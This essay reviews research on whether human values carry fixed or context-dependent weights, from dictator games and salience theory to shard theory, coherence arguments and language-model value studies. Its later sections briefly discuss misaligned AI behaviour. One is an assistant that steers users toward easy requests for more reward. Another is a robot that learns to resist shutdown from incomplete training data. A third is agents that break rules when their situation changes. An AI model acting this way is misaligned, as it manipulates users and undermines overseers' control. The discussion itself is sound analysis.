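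People's values also change in ways that everyone shares, which these correlations can't show. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large new study in which values shifted predictably with age. Earlier research found that older people tend to care more about conservation and less about openness to change.

People's own impressions are a poor guide to how their values change. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 934 people across four studies to rate their past, present and future values. Participants generally thought their values changed. In the first study, British students who rated both self-transcendence and self-enhancement thought that both had become more important to them and would become more important still. But when researchers follow people over time, these values usually move in opposite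 directions. The students may have imagined becoming both richer and kinder without considering the conflicts between the two.

### Important values change less

Stability also depends on how much a person cares about the value. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants chose the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five, so they couldn't rate everything highly. The researchers used quantile correlations to estimate stability from the 20th to the 80th percentile of importance.

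More important values tended to be more stable. The researchers ran the same analysis on 15 narrow personality traits in 2,424 of these people and found no such pattern. The traits were about as stable in people who had them strongly as in people who had them weakly, and often slightly less stable at the extremes.

Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. Earlier studies found that people act more on the values they care about most, so those values would be strengthened most. For example, a man who values tradition might go to church every week, and each visit reminds him why he cares about it. Someone indifferent to tradition has no such routine, and his view of it may drift.

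The questionnaires could also explain part of the result. People may know which values they put first and choose them every time, but have no settled order for the rest and come closer to guessing among them. The personality questionnaire asked people to agree or disagree with one statement at a time, so they never had to make such guesses. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to measure values and traits in the same format.

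The participants' values may also have been unusually stable. Fewer than four in ten people who completed the first values survey also completed the last. Those who stayed were older on average and placed less importance on stimulation, hedonism and achievement than those who left.

If the pattern is real, it suggests that a person's most important values have a lasting component, which fits fixed weights or activation better than weights that depend only on passing circumstances. But it doesn't show that each of these values has the same weight in every choice. Suppose a woman gives security a weight of 0.8 at work and 0.2 at home, and spends half her waking hours in each place. If she answers a questionnaire by averaging over her life, she will report 0.5 both this year and two years from now, although she never makes a choice with that weight.

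Her answer might change if she retired. If she then spends all her time at home, the average weight she gives security will fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though her weight at home is the same as before. This fall could easily be mistaken for a change in how much she cares about security, because major life events that require people to adjust several parts of their lives can change their values, according to Lake and colleagues.

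## Does the weight a person gives a value depend on how the choice is presented?

A questionnaire can show that a person ranks concern for others above wealth, but not how much money they would give up for others. Decision researchers estimate that amount from the trade-offs people make.

Suppose a bag of ordinary coffee costs $8, and a fair-trade bag, which promises the growers a better price, costs $10. If Nadia buys the fair-trade bag, the benefit to the growers is worth at least $2 to her. If she goes back to ordinary coffee when the fair-trade bag reaches $13, that benefit is worth less than $5 to her. At some price in between she is indifferent, so the weight she gives the growers times their benefit equals the weight she gives money times the extra cost. The ratio of the first weight to the second is the extra cost divided by the growers' benefit. We can learn only this ratio from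 her trade-offs, because someone who cared twice as much about both growers and money would buy the same coffee. The ratio also depends on how much good Nadia thinks the label does.

In a method called matching, researchers can ask Nadia to name the price at which the two bags would be equally attractive, instead of watching her choose at many prices. If her weights are fixed, the two methods should agree. For example, if she says $11, she should buy the fair-trade bag at $10 and refuse it at $13.

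### Road deaths and money

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed that choice and matching can disagree badly. In one of their problems, about 600 people a year die on Israel's roads, and the government is considering two safety programs:

| Program | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
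| Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two thirds of the people who had to choose preferred program X, which costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more casualties. That is about $614,000 for each additional casualty prevented, so those who chose X valued preventing a casualty at least that much.

Other people saw the same table with the cost of X left blank and filled in the amount that would make the two programs equally good. Anyone who valued averting a casualty at $614,000 or more should have written at least $55 million, but fewer than one in ten people wrote that much. Someone who wrote $40 million was willing to pay an extra $28 million to avert 70 more casualties, or $400,000 each.

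Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that people rely more on the most important, or prominent, attribute when they choose than when they match. Someone who has to pick a program may look for a good reason, and saving more lives is one. Matching instead draws attention to the exchange rate between lives and money.

The fixed-weight model has trouble explaining this, because both groups saw the same programs and nothing suggests they understood them differently. But the result counts against fixed weights only if both answers express what people care about, and matching answers may not. Program Y prevents 30 casualties for $12 million, or $400,000 each. A respondent could apply that rate to the 100 casualties that X prevents and write $40 million without consulting any values. Tversky also thought that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, so a question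 about dollars may make people think harder about dollars. If this effect fully explained the gap, the gap should shrink or reverse when people fill in a number of casualties instead.

The gap itself appeared again in a much larger recent test. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* describes preregistered experiments with 1,348 people, including both a diverse Swedish sample and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants first gave answers that made two medical treatments equally attractive, one better on health and the other on cost, and later chose between such treatments. If they were indifferent, they would have picked each about half the time, but the general sample chose the treatment with the lower health risk in 92 percent of cases, and the experts in 84 percent.

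These percentages are less informative about weights than they look, because when two options are exactly tied, the slightest extra concern for health is enough to decide every choice. A person could also keep the same weights and always break ties in favor of health. The road-safety result doesn't have this problem, because most people's matching answers put program X well below the alternative.

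If the gap does reflect weights, it fits the activation model and the context-weight model equally well, because nobody measured activation separately in these experiments.

### Giving less because one could have taken

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with a stranger, who has no say. A 2011 meta-analysis cited in *Taking games* found that about 64 percent of dictators give something and that the average gift is 28 percent of the money. Many economists took such gifts as a measure of how much people care about others.

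In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested this reading with students at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to keep or share. In some versions, dictators could also take money from the other player. In one version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What dictators could do | Dictators | Gave money | Average transfer |
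|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The second row is the most surprising. Suppose a student most prefers to give $2 and likes other divisions less the further they are from that. She likes taking $1 less than giving nothing, which she has already rejected, so she should ignore the new option and still give $2. If everyone ranked divisions this way, 71 percent of dictators would still have given something, but only half as many did.

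Nicholas Bardsley had found much the same in an experiment published in 2008, and other researchers have repeated the result. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, cite a 2013 replication in which the share of people who gave fell from 74 to 34 percent. In their own experiment with Czech students, it fell from 64 to 42 percent, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Engel's meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, reported no significant effect of a taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed it in 2014 and traced this to how Engel had coded the option. With their coding, the option significantly reduced giving.

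Abraham and Krčál also tried a version in which the recipient first decided whether to enter the game, as someone might decide whether to ask for help. In this version, the share of dictators who gave fell only from 50 to 43 percent when taking was possible. They suggest that it gives a steadier measure of concern for others. But with about 35 dictators in each group, this fall was not significantly different from the fall in the other version, so the result is at most weak evidence for their suggestion.

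### Did generosity weigh less, or did giving nothing mean something else?

Giving nothing is the most selfish choice a dictator can make when she can only give, but it looks like restraint when she could have taken $5. List suggests that the option to take changes which social norms apply and gives dictators the "moral authority" to give nothing. Abraham and Krčál asked dictators what they thought recipients expected, and the answers fit this explanation. On average, dictators thought recipients expected to receive 25 units, each worth 4 euro cents, when dictators could only give, and to lose 17 units when dictators could also take.

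Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, turned this idea into a model in which people care about money and about acting appropriately:

U(x) = β × money + γ × appropriateness

Here β and γ are constant weights. To measure appropriateness, Krupka and Weber described several dictator games to 199 students who did not play them. The students rated each possible act from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate), and could earn money by matching the rating most others gave. Keeping everything scored −0.75 in List's standard game, but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1. The rating of an equal split hardly changed.

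From List's data, Krupka and Weber estimated β at 1.46 per dollar and γ at 1.94. The better rating therefore made keeping everything more attractive by 1.94 × 0.49 = 0.95, as much as another 65 cents would have. Under the logistic rule they used, this multiplies the odds of keeping everything instead of splitting equally by about 2.6, although neither weight has changed. On this account, the taking option changes vᵢ(x), how well an act serves a value, but not wᵢ. The value involved may be closer to what Schwartz calls conformity than to generosity, since it is a desire to act as others think proper.

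The same model explains the results of an experiment in which dictators could leave the game with $10 without the other player ever learning that there had been anything to share. This option cut average sharing by about half. Leaving produces the same payoffs as keeping all $10, but students rated its appropriateness at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping everything in an ordinary game. Krupka and Weber estimated that people in this experiment would give up $5.68 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In another $10 game, which Krupka and Weber ran themselves, the figure was $5.66. This close agreement suggests that the weights do not change freely with context.

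In List's game, however, the figure was only $2.67. Krupka and Weber point out that List's dictators had only half as much money to divide. That may explain the lower figure, but it also means that the amount people will give up to act properly is not a fixed number of dollars. When Krupka and Weber used weights from their own $10 game to predict behavior in List's $5 game, they got the direction of the changes right but predicted too much fairness.

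Their direct test of whether the option to take changed the weight on appropriateness was also weak. The estimated weight was about a third lower when taking was possible, but the difference was not significant. With only 70 dictators, the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 90 percent. So a change in meaning is enough to explain List's result, but the weight may have changed too.

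Researchers can also change the meaning of an act without adding an option. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, some dictators started with $10 and the other player with nothing, while in other pairs both players started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. The possible final divisions were identical. Students rated the social appropriateness of an $8–$2 split at −0.44 if the dictator reached it by giving $2 and −0.67 if she reached it by taking $3. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37 percent of dictators who started with $5 split the money equally, compared with 17 percent of those who started with $10.

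*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) replicated the ratings in a preregistered study of 751 Americans, who again judged taking to be worse than not giving. The effect on behavior is less certain, and *The power of moral words* (2019) lists five studies that did not find it. People apparently agree that taking is worse, but this doesn't reliably change what they do when the outcomes are the same.

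### Giving extra weight to what stands out

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed salience theory, which explains how weights might change predictably. They first applied it to gambling in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2012), where they propose that people focus on the payoffs that stand out, so a large prize counts for more than its probability justifies. *Salience and Consumer Choice* extends the theory to goods. In this version, a product's attribute is salient if it is especially far from the average among the options, and people give salient attributes disproportionate weight.

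A common formula for how much an attribute with the level a stands out from the average level ā is:

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

In a simple version of the theory, a shopper compares σ for a product's benefits, b, with σ for its price, p. She then multiplies whichever stands out less by δ, a number between 0 and 1:

- If the benefits stand out more: U = b − δp
- If the price stands out more: U = δb − p

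Suppose Maria needs a jacket. One made by well-paid workers is worth $120 to her, and an ordinary one is worth $100. A discount store sells them for $38 and $20. With fixed weights, she would gain $120 − $38 = $82 from the first and $100 − $20 = $80 from the second, so she would buy the first.

But the prices differ proportionally much more than the benefits. For the better-made jacket, σ is 10/230 = 0.04 for benefits and 9/67 = 0.13 for price. Price also stands out for the ordinary jacket. If δ is 0.5, the better-made jacket is worth 60 − 38 = 22 to Maria and the ordinary one is worth 50 − 20 = 30, so she buys the ordinary one.

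In an expensive store, the same jackets cost $116 and $98. The difference is still $18, but small compared with the prices. The benefits of both jackets now stand out slightly more than their prices (0.043 against 0.040 for the first). She now values the jackets at 120 − 58 = 62 and 100 − 49 = 51, so she buys the one made by well-paid workers.

Maria's concern for the workers is worth $20 in both stores. Her choices differ only because δ reduces the effect of whichever attribute stands out less. Salience theory is therefore a kind of activation model, in which the more salient attribute has an activation of 1 and the other δ. Unlike the general activation model, it has a rule for which attribute will be more active, so researchers can work out its predictions before anyone chooses.

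Maria's two purchases alone wouldn't prove the theory. An extra $18 may feel smaller when a jacket already costs nearly $100, so fixed weights could produce the same choices. A better test is to add a third jacket. This changes the averages, and so might reverse her choice between the first two, even though those jackets are the same as before.

The simple formula makes the wrong prediction for the road-safety problem. For program X, σ is 0.24 for cost and 0.03 for casualties. Describing the programs by casualties prevented, 100 and 30, raises σ for casualties to 0.21, which is still lower than for cost. Cost also stands out more than casualties for program Y. The formula therefore predicts that people will give cost extra weight and favor the cheaper program, but most chose the one that saved more lives. An attribute can evidently dominate a choice because people think it matters more, even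 when its numbers don't stand out.

### Do people find their preferences or make them up?

If changes in presentation can alter the apparent weight of a value, perhaps people have no settled weights until someone asks. Slovic, who co-wrote the road-safety study, argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. Tversky thought that perhaps the main evidence for this was that people answer differently when asked in equivalent ways. To explain how people construct preferences, John Payne and James Bettman, who study consumer decisions, proposed that people have several strategies for deciding and pick one that suits the task, partly to save effort. Someone in a hurry might compare two charities only on how many people they help, and with more time might also look at their costs. Her effective weight on cost would then rise from zero without any change in what she believes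 or cares about in general.

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from experiments that vary what it costs to give. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether a single well-behaved set of preferences could explain how people give. They used a dictator game in which the price of giving changed from one decision to the next.

A person's choices are inconsistent if no single ranking of the outcomes can explain them all. Suppose Leo has $10, and the other player gets $1 for each dollar Leo gives up. Leo keeps $3 and gives $7, though he could have kept $7 and given $2 with a dollar left over. Then he has $8, and the other player gets $2 for each dollar Leo gives up. This time Leo keeps $7 and gives up $1, so the other player gets $2, though he could have kept $3 and given the other player $7 with $1.50 left over. He preferred the more generous of these two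 divisions in the first decision and the less generous one in the second.

Andreoni and Miller found that over 98 percent of participants made choices consistent with well-behaved preferences. This makes it unlikely that people decide haphazardly each time.

The result doesn't show that the preferences existed beforehand. A student who has never thought about sharing money with strangers might decide in the first round to divide everything equally, then stick to that rule. She would pass the test perfectly with a preference she had formed minutes earlier. The participants also made all their decisions in the same kind of game. A person could have one consistent set of preferences when she can only give and another when she can also take, so the result is compatible with List's. It fits both fixed weights and weights that change only when the presentation changes.

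The experimental economist Charles Plott explained the evidence that preferences are constructed in a different way. In his 1996 "discovered preference hypothesis", he argued that people respond impulsively to unfamiliar tasks, but that practice and feedback bring their choices into line with preferences they had all along. Most people have never had to put a price on a road death, so we shouldn't expect their first attempt to be reliable. If Plott is right, differences between choice and matching should shrink with experience.

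The health-care experiments are a rough test of Plott's view. The experts set priorities for a living or study how others do it, yet they departed from their own matching answers almost as often as the public did. This counts somewhat against Plott, but he could reply that their work doesn't provide the right kind of experience. Shoppers soon find out if they overpay for coffee, but an official who funds the wrong treatment may never know. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so a bad answer had no consequences. A fairer test would have people make the same kind of real trade-off many times, see the results, and then answer in both ways.

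Itamar Simonson, whose early work on consumer choice showed how adding options changes what people buy, also came to think that the case for constructed preferences was overstated. He argued in 2008 that people have inherent preferences, some of which remain dormant until they meet the right object. A man who has never eaten a mango can't have constructed a liking for it in advance, but the experimenter doesn't determine whether he enjoys his first one. Similarly, someone might discover how much she cares about the elderly when her neighbor falls ill. The way a choice is presented may still affect what she does, but her inherent preferences limit how much.

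Simonson's view is close to the activation model because both assume that something constant lies behind varying choices. It also has the same weakness, since a defender can explain any failure to act on a preference by saying the preference was dormant. Researchers could test the view by measuring a person's weights in one setting and using them to predict her choices in another. Krupka and Weber did something similar when they applied weights from one dictator game to others, but they estimated average weights for groups, not individuals.

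## Does the human evidence tell us how an artificial agent's values would be organized?

Artificial agents also have to make trade-offs. An assistant that books travel weighs price against comfort, and one that answers medical questions may have to weigh honesty against reassurance. If the weight people give a value depends on the situation, we might expect the same of these agents. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what an agent has in common with people, which depends on how its developers made it.

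The human findings would carry over to an agent built to learn and decide as a human mind does only if it shared whatever makes people's values depend on context. If people forget about helping because they can attend to only a few things at once, an agent that can attend to thousands might not forget. Developers can also copy the effect without its cause. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents (2026)* describes an agent in which the context activates particular Schwartz values. It works this way by design, so it isn't evidence that other agents would.

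Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. An agent that only imitates text doesn't need the psychological mechanism that links people's values to their behavior. The human findings could still apply to it if the text records how people's choices vary with context and the agent learns that pattern. But text can be a poor record of behavior. An agent that had read only Bickman's interviews about litter would expect nearly everyone to pick it up, when in fact few people did.

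An agent that imitates people could also have weights that vary with context, even if each person's weights were fixed. Suppose sailors always give safety a weight of 0.3 and insurers always give it 0.8. An agent that imitates both will use 0.3 in a conversation about sailing and 0.8 in one about insurance, so a difference between people becomes a difference between situations for the agent. Evidence that people have fixed weights would therefore not be enough to expect fixed weights in an agent that imitates them.

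Developers usually go on to train language models on human judgments, such as which of two answers is better. For the human evidence to apply here, the agent has to share only the pattern in those judgments, and the findings about how people express their preferences apply to the training data itself. People in the road-safety study relied more on the most important attribute when they chose between options than when they matched them. If raters do the same, an agent trained on their choices may learn to put more weight on accuracy, relative to brevity, than one trained on answers that raters had adjusted until they seemed equally good. But raters who all follow one rulebook may produce an agent that is more uniform than any of them.

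### Shard theory

In 2022, the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of how values form that resembles the activation model. It is based on reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making," which Turner and Pope call shards.

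Suppose a man tells a joke and finds his friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. After many such occasions, he has a shard that favors seeing his friend when he is in situations like those in which the shard formed. Similarly, a baby who has enjoyed juice may develop a shard that makes her reach for the bottle when she sees it but has no effect when there is no juice. If several shards are active at once, each influences the person toward certain plans, and what the person does depends on how these influences combine.

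Shard theory allows a shard's importance to vary, so it is compatible with context weights as well as activation. It lacks a precise definition of a shard, which makes it hard to test, but Turner has offered some informal predictions. For example, if an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always somewhere on the right, Turner expects it to acquire a tendency to go right that operates in some situations, alongside any general ability to search for the exit.

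### How far does shard theory rest on human psychology?

The podcast AXRP (2023) describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Turner and Pope assume that most of the circuitry in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out random, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense and by reinforcement. These assumptions don't come from experiments on value priming, so the failed replications don't refute the theory. Unscrambling sentences is also unlike the situations in which people's kindness has been rewarded, so shard theory gives little reason to expect the task to make them kinder.

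Shard theory's closest support in psychology comes from research on conditioning, in which animals and people learn to respond to cues that came before a reward. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, notes this similarity but objects that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a girl whose parents praise her for telling the truth might reason that cheating in an exam is also dishonest and refuse to cheat, even though nobody has rewarded her for refusing. We can't learn from conditioning research alone how far reasoning spreads a value like this.

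Another objection is that political attitudes and many other values are partly heritable, which seems odd if people learn their values from scratch. Turner replies that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, yet genes are unlikely to contain any mathematics. They may instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes heritability weak evidence for or against the view that people learn their values from scratch.

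The human evidence makes shard theory plausible but does little to confirm it. That may not matter much for artificial agents, because many neural networks do start out random and learn by prediction and reinforcement, whether or not the brain does. It is still uncertain whether such training produces many influences tied to contexts or one goal that applies everywhere. Researchers can study this in the networks, where they can measure what is active separately from what the agent chooses.

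### Would an inconsistent agent lose out?

The main argument against expecting context-dependent values in capable agents is that others could exploit such agents. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a clinic. After reading a storm report, it gives safety a high weight and will pay up to $1,200 for a spare generator. After reading the budget, it will sell the generator for anything over $800. A trader shows it the storm report and sells it a generator for $1,100, then shows it the budget and buys the generator back for $900. The agent has lost $200 and again has no spare generator, and the trader can repeat the process.

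Economists call the exploitation of an agent's inconsistent preferences a money pump. In the classic version, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a 2025 study showing that inconsistent preferences make language models exploitable in this way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that such considerations push agents toward consistently doing whatever makes their favored outcomes more likely.

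Agents might also become more consistent by reflecting. In Turner's example, someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds daydreams about dogs at work. She may end up with less money for either, so both concerns give her a reason to change her habits. Turner expects many agents made of shards to become more consistent if they have enough time and can modify themselves. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well but that greater intelligence and reflection will probably turn later ones into maximizers of some goal.

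Training may add to this pressure. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), larger models have more consistent preferences, reasoning reduces inconsistency, and developers increasingly train for consistency directly. Agents that work together also need to predict each other. But an agent can be predictable without giving its values the same weight in every situation, for example if it is always gentle with the bereaved and always blunt with editors.

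### Consistency without context-free weights

Suppose the clinic's agent buys the generator for $1,100 just before a real storm and sells it for $900 afterward. The prices are the same as before, but now the clinic has paid $200 for protection during the storm, which may be a good deal. The agent can consistently value a generator more during a storm than in fair weather. The trader's scheme was exploitative because only what the agent had been reading had changed. To condemn the trades in that scheme but not the ones around the storm, we have to decide which differences between situations should matter to the agent, and we can't determine that from consistency alone.

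Even the agent that responds to what it reads could avoid losing money to the trader without changing its weights. It might foresee that it will sell for $900 and refuse to buy for $1,100. Or it might follow a rule that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and never accept something worse than an option it has already turned down. By buying the generator, the agent turned down keeping its $1,100. Selling for $900 would leave it $200 poorer with no generator, so it would refuse. Philosophers proposed this rule for agents that have no preference between some options, but it also works here. More generally, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid pursuing strategies that are worse than some available alternative.

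Training a model for consistency doesn't necessarily make its weights the same in every context either. Andrews suggests penalizing a model when its choices fail consistency tests like the one Andreoni and Miller used. He recommends giving the model a single role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. A model could then weigh cost heavily as a family shopper and lightly as a wedding planner without being penalized. Andrews also stresses that a model can pass every consistency test and still have terrible goals.

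Limited computing power might even favor situational activation. *Math for AI safety* points out that the standard theory of rational choice assumes unlimited computation. An agent that considered every value before every choice would waste much of its effort. Ignoring values that seldom matter in a given kind of task, such as the beauty of nature when correcting a spreadsheet, saves work but occasionally leads to a mistake.

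Making context-dependent values fully consistent can also create a problem. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total. It gains 6 by persuading a user to make the easy request instead of the hard one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest designing agents that rank outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences. Such an agent would do each task well but have no reason to steer the user toward a particular task. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into agents at scale.

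### One utility function can describe anything

We can always describe a context-dependent agent as if it had fixed preferences. If V(x, s) is the total that the context-weight model gives option x in situation s, then the agent always picks the option with the highest V. The weights vary with the situation, but V itself is a fixed function because the situation is one of its inputs.

The same trick works for an agent with no values at all. If we give a score of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else, it maximizes its score perfectly. This is why AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior. The researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts it as technically sound but argues that Shah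 overlooked an important connection between coherence and goals.

Asking whether some utility function fits an agent is therefore uninformative, and a better question is whether a short list of context-free weights predicts its choices well. With ten values and 200 situations, a model with fixed weights has 10 weights, while a model whose weights can vary freely by situation has 2,000. Researchers could estimate the 10 weights from choices in half the situations and use them to predict choices in the other half. If the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of models that take the situation into account, the 10 weights would describe the agent well, however it works inside. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) similarly argues that the true test of coherence is whether an agent's preferences generalize to new cases.

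### How a fitted weight can mislead

Suppose an agent chooses between a frank answer and a flattering one that are equally good except in honesty. The agent gives honesty a weight of 2 when that value is active and 0 when it isn't. Under the logistic rule, the probability of a frank answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is the weight. The probability is therefore 88 percent when honesty is active and 50 percent when it isn't.

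In ordinary conversations, honesty is active half the time, so the agent is frank in 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 50 = 69 percent of them. A researcher who assumes a fixed weight will estimate it at about 0.8, the value that gives 69 percent. More data won't reveal the error. After 10,000 conversations, the researcher would be confident that the weight was between about 0.76 and 0.84, although the agent never uses a weight in that range.

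The company then puts the agent on a medical website, where honesty is active 90 percent of the time:

| Setting | Honesty active | Actual frank answers | Predicted from fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Medical website | 90% | 84% | 69% |
| Party-planning service | 10% | 54% | 69% |

The researcher underestimates the agent's honesty on the medical website and overestimates it at the party-planning service. The fitted weight reflects both the agent and the conversations in which the researcher observed it.

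The fitted weight can fail to predict the agent's answers even in ordinary conversations if the stakes change. Suppose the difference in honesty between the two answers doubles. The fitted weight predicts that 83 percent of answers will be frank, but the actual figure is 74 percent, because the agent is frank 98 percent of the time when honesty is active and still only 50 percent when it isn't. Since honesty is active half the time, the average can't exceed 75 percent, however high the stakes, unless higher stakes make honesty more likely to be active. Researchers could look for such a ceiling, although an agent that answered at random half the time would have one too.

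Recording what activates the value would solve this problem, because the researcher could then estimate the weights of 2 and 0 separately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* describes a more serious version of the same error. A robot should shut down if its supervisor wants it to and otherwise keep working. If its training data omit what the supervisor wanted, the robot learns to prefer whichever action was right in most cases. A robot whose supervisors mostly wanted it to keep working may learn to resist being shut down.

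### When we don't know how someone decides

Engineers face this problem when they use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. The usual method assumes that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. With two options, this is the logistic rule from the example, with the weight multiplied by a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. Engineers can infer only the product from behavior, so an agent that cares a lot about honesty but chooses carelessly can look the same as a careful one that cares less.

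In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem is much worse if we don't know what kinds of mistakes people make. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. Even if we know what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into that behavior. A woman who always tells the truth might love honesty and act rationally, or hate honesty and always do the opposite of what she wants.

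Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, even though we would normally dismiss it as absurd, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Another very simple explanation is that the woman wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, which is how one utility function can describe any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less conclusively, that a realistic account of human values and biases is more complex than these empty explanations.

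To infer values, we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. Hardly anyone would conclude that people with higher digits value wine more. We treat this effect as an error, but most of us would think it sensible for a storm to change how much someone values a generator.

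An assistant that learned only from watching the man who walked past the spilled groceries couldn't know whether to remind him of his concern for strangers. If that concern was inactive, an assistant that wanted to help him live by his values should have reminded him, but if strangers mattered less to him when he was in a hurry, a reminder would have been nagging.

### Preferences that belong to a context

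Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the common practice of training AI on human preferences as if they were fixed and independent of context. Raters usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A model of these judgments may be a good guide to following instructions but not to what the raters want from life. In narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, people can often settle on one way of trading quality against cost. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have no settled way of trading political freedom against material security.

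As an alternative, they propose that people evaluate the options by each value separately, then combine the evaluations in a way that suits the context before deciding. In the notation of the three models, this resembles context weights, except that people may sometimes be unable to combine the values. This is a proposal for how to model people, so it doesn't show that people's weights vary, but it gives engineers a reason to record the context with each judgment.

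One way to learn where people's values apply is to ask them. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* argues against averaging values across people who live in different contexts, and describes a process in which people reason about their values and where they apply. This may capture differences that people endorse, such as being more frank with a friend than with a stranger, but it would probably miss differences they don't notice. Few seminarians would have said that helping a sick man matters only when they have time to spare, so an agent trained on their answers might be more reliably helpful than they were.

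## Do language models show stable value priorities?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, in sessions that share no memory, and change a single sentence between sessions, which they can't do with people. The results so far are mixed. Large models rank values in much the same order when researchers repeat a question in the same form, and different models produce similar rankings. But small changes to the question's form can alter the answers, and in one recent set of experiments a change in the situation led agents to break a rule they had almost always followed.

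As in people, a value that a model states but doesn't act on may have been inactive, or it may have been outweighed, for example by an instruction in the prompt. The model may also lack the value. If the measure is unreliable, there may be no mismatch to explain.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models from American and Chinese companies a 40-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 3,000 Reddit posts by people asking for advice. For each post, two models wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, and each question offered four of these. In one post, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing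 a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle. The researchers also gave the questionnaire and more than 100 of the questions to 47 Americans.

Huang and colleagues then compared how highly the models and the people rated each value with how often they chose the matching actions. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. They conclude that both have a "knowledge-action gap."

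These figures resemble the correlations in studies of people, but most of those studies compared many people on one value, while Huang and colleagues compared ten values within a profile. With only ten points, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so neither figure is clearly different from zero or from the other.

Much of the gap may come from the measures, because actions that express some values make better advice than others. Proposing a meeting, for example, is a sensible reply to the mother even for someone who cares little about the value it was written to express. The models' average questionnaire ratings correlated at 0.91 with people's, and their average choices correlated at 0.99. Such a close match would be odd if the models failed to act on their values because of a fault in their training.

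In a second experiment, four of the models had to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and they picked correctly 88.7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers instead told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value, accuracy fell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.9 percent on average and 6.6 percent for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. But someone who strongly values achievement also cares about other things and might reasonably choose a kinder option, so the second instruction doesn't have a single right answer.

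### What does a model's questionnaire answer mean?

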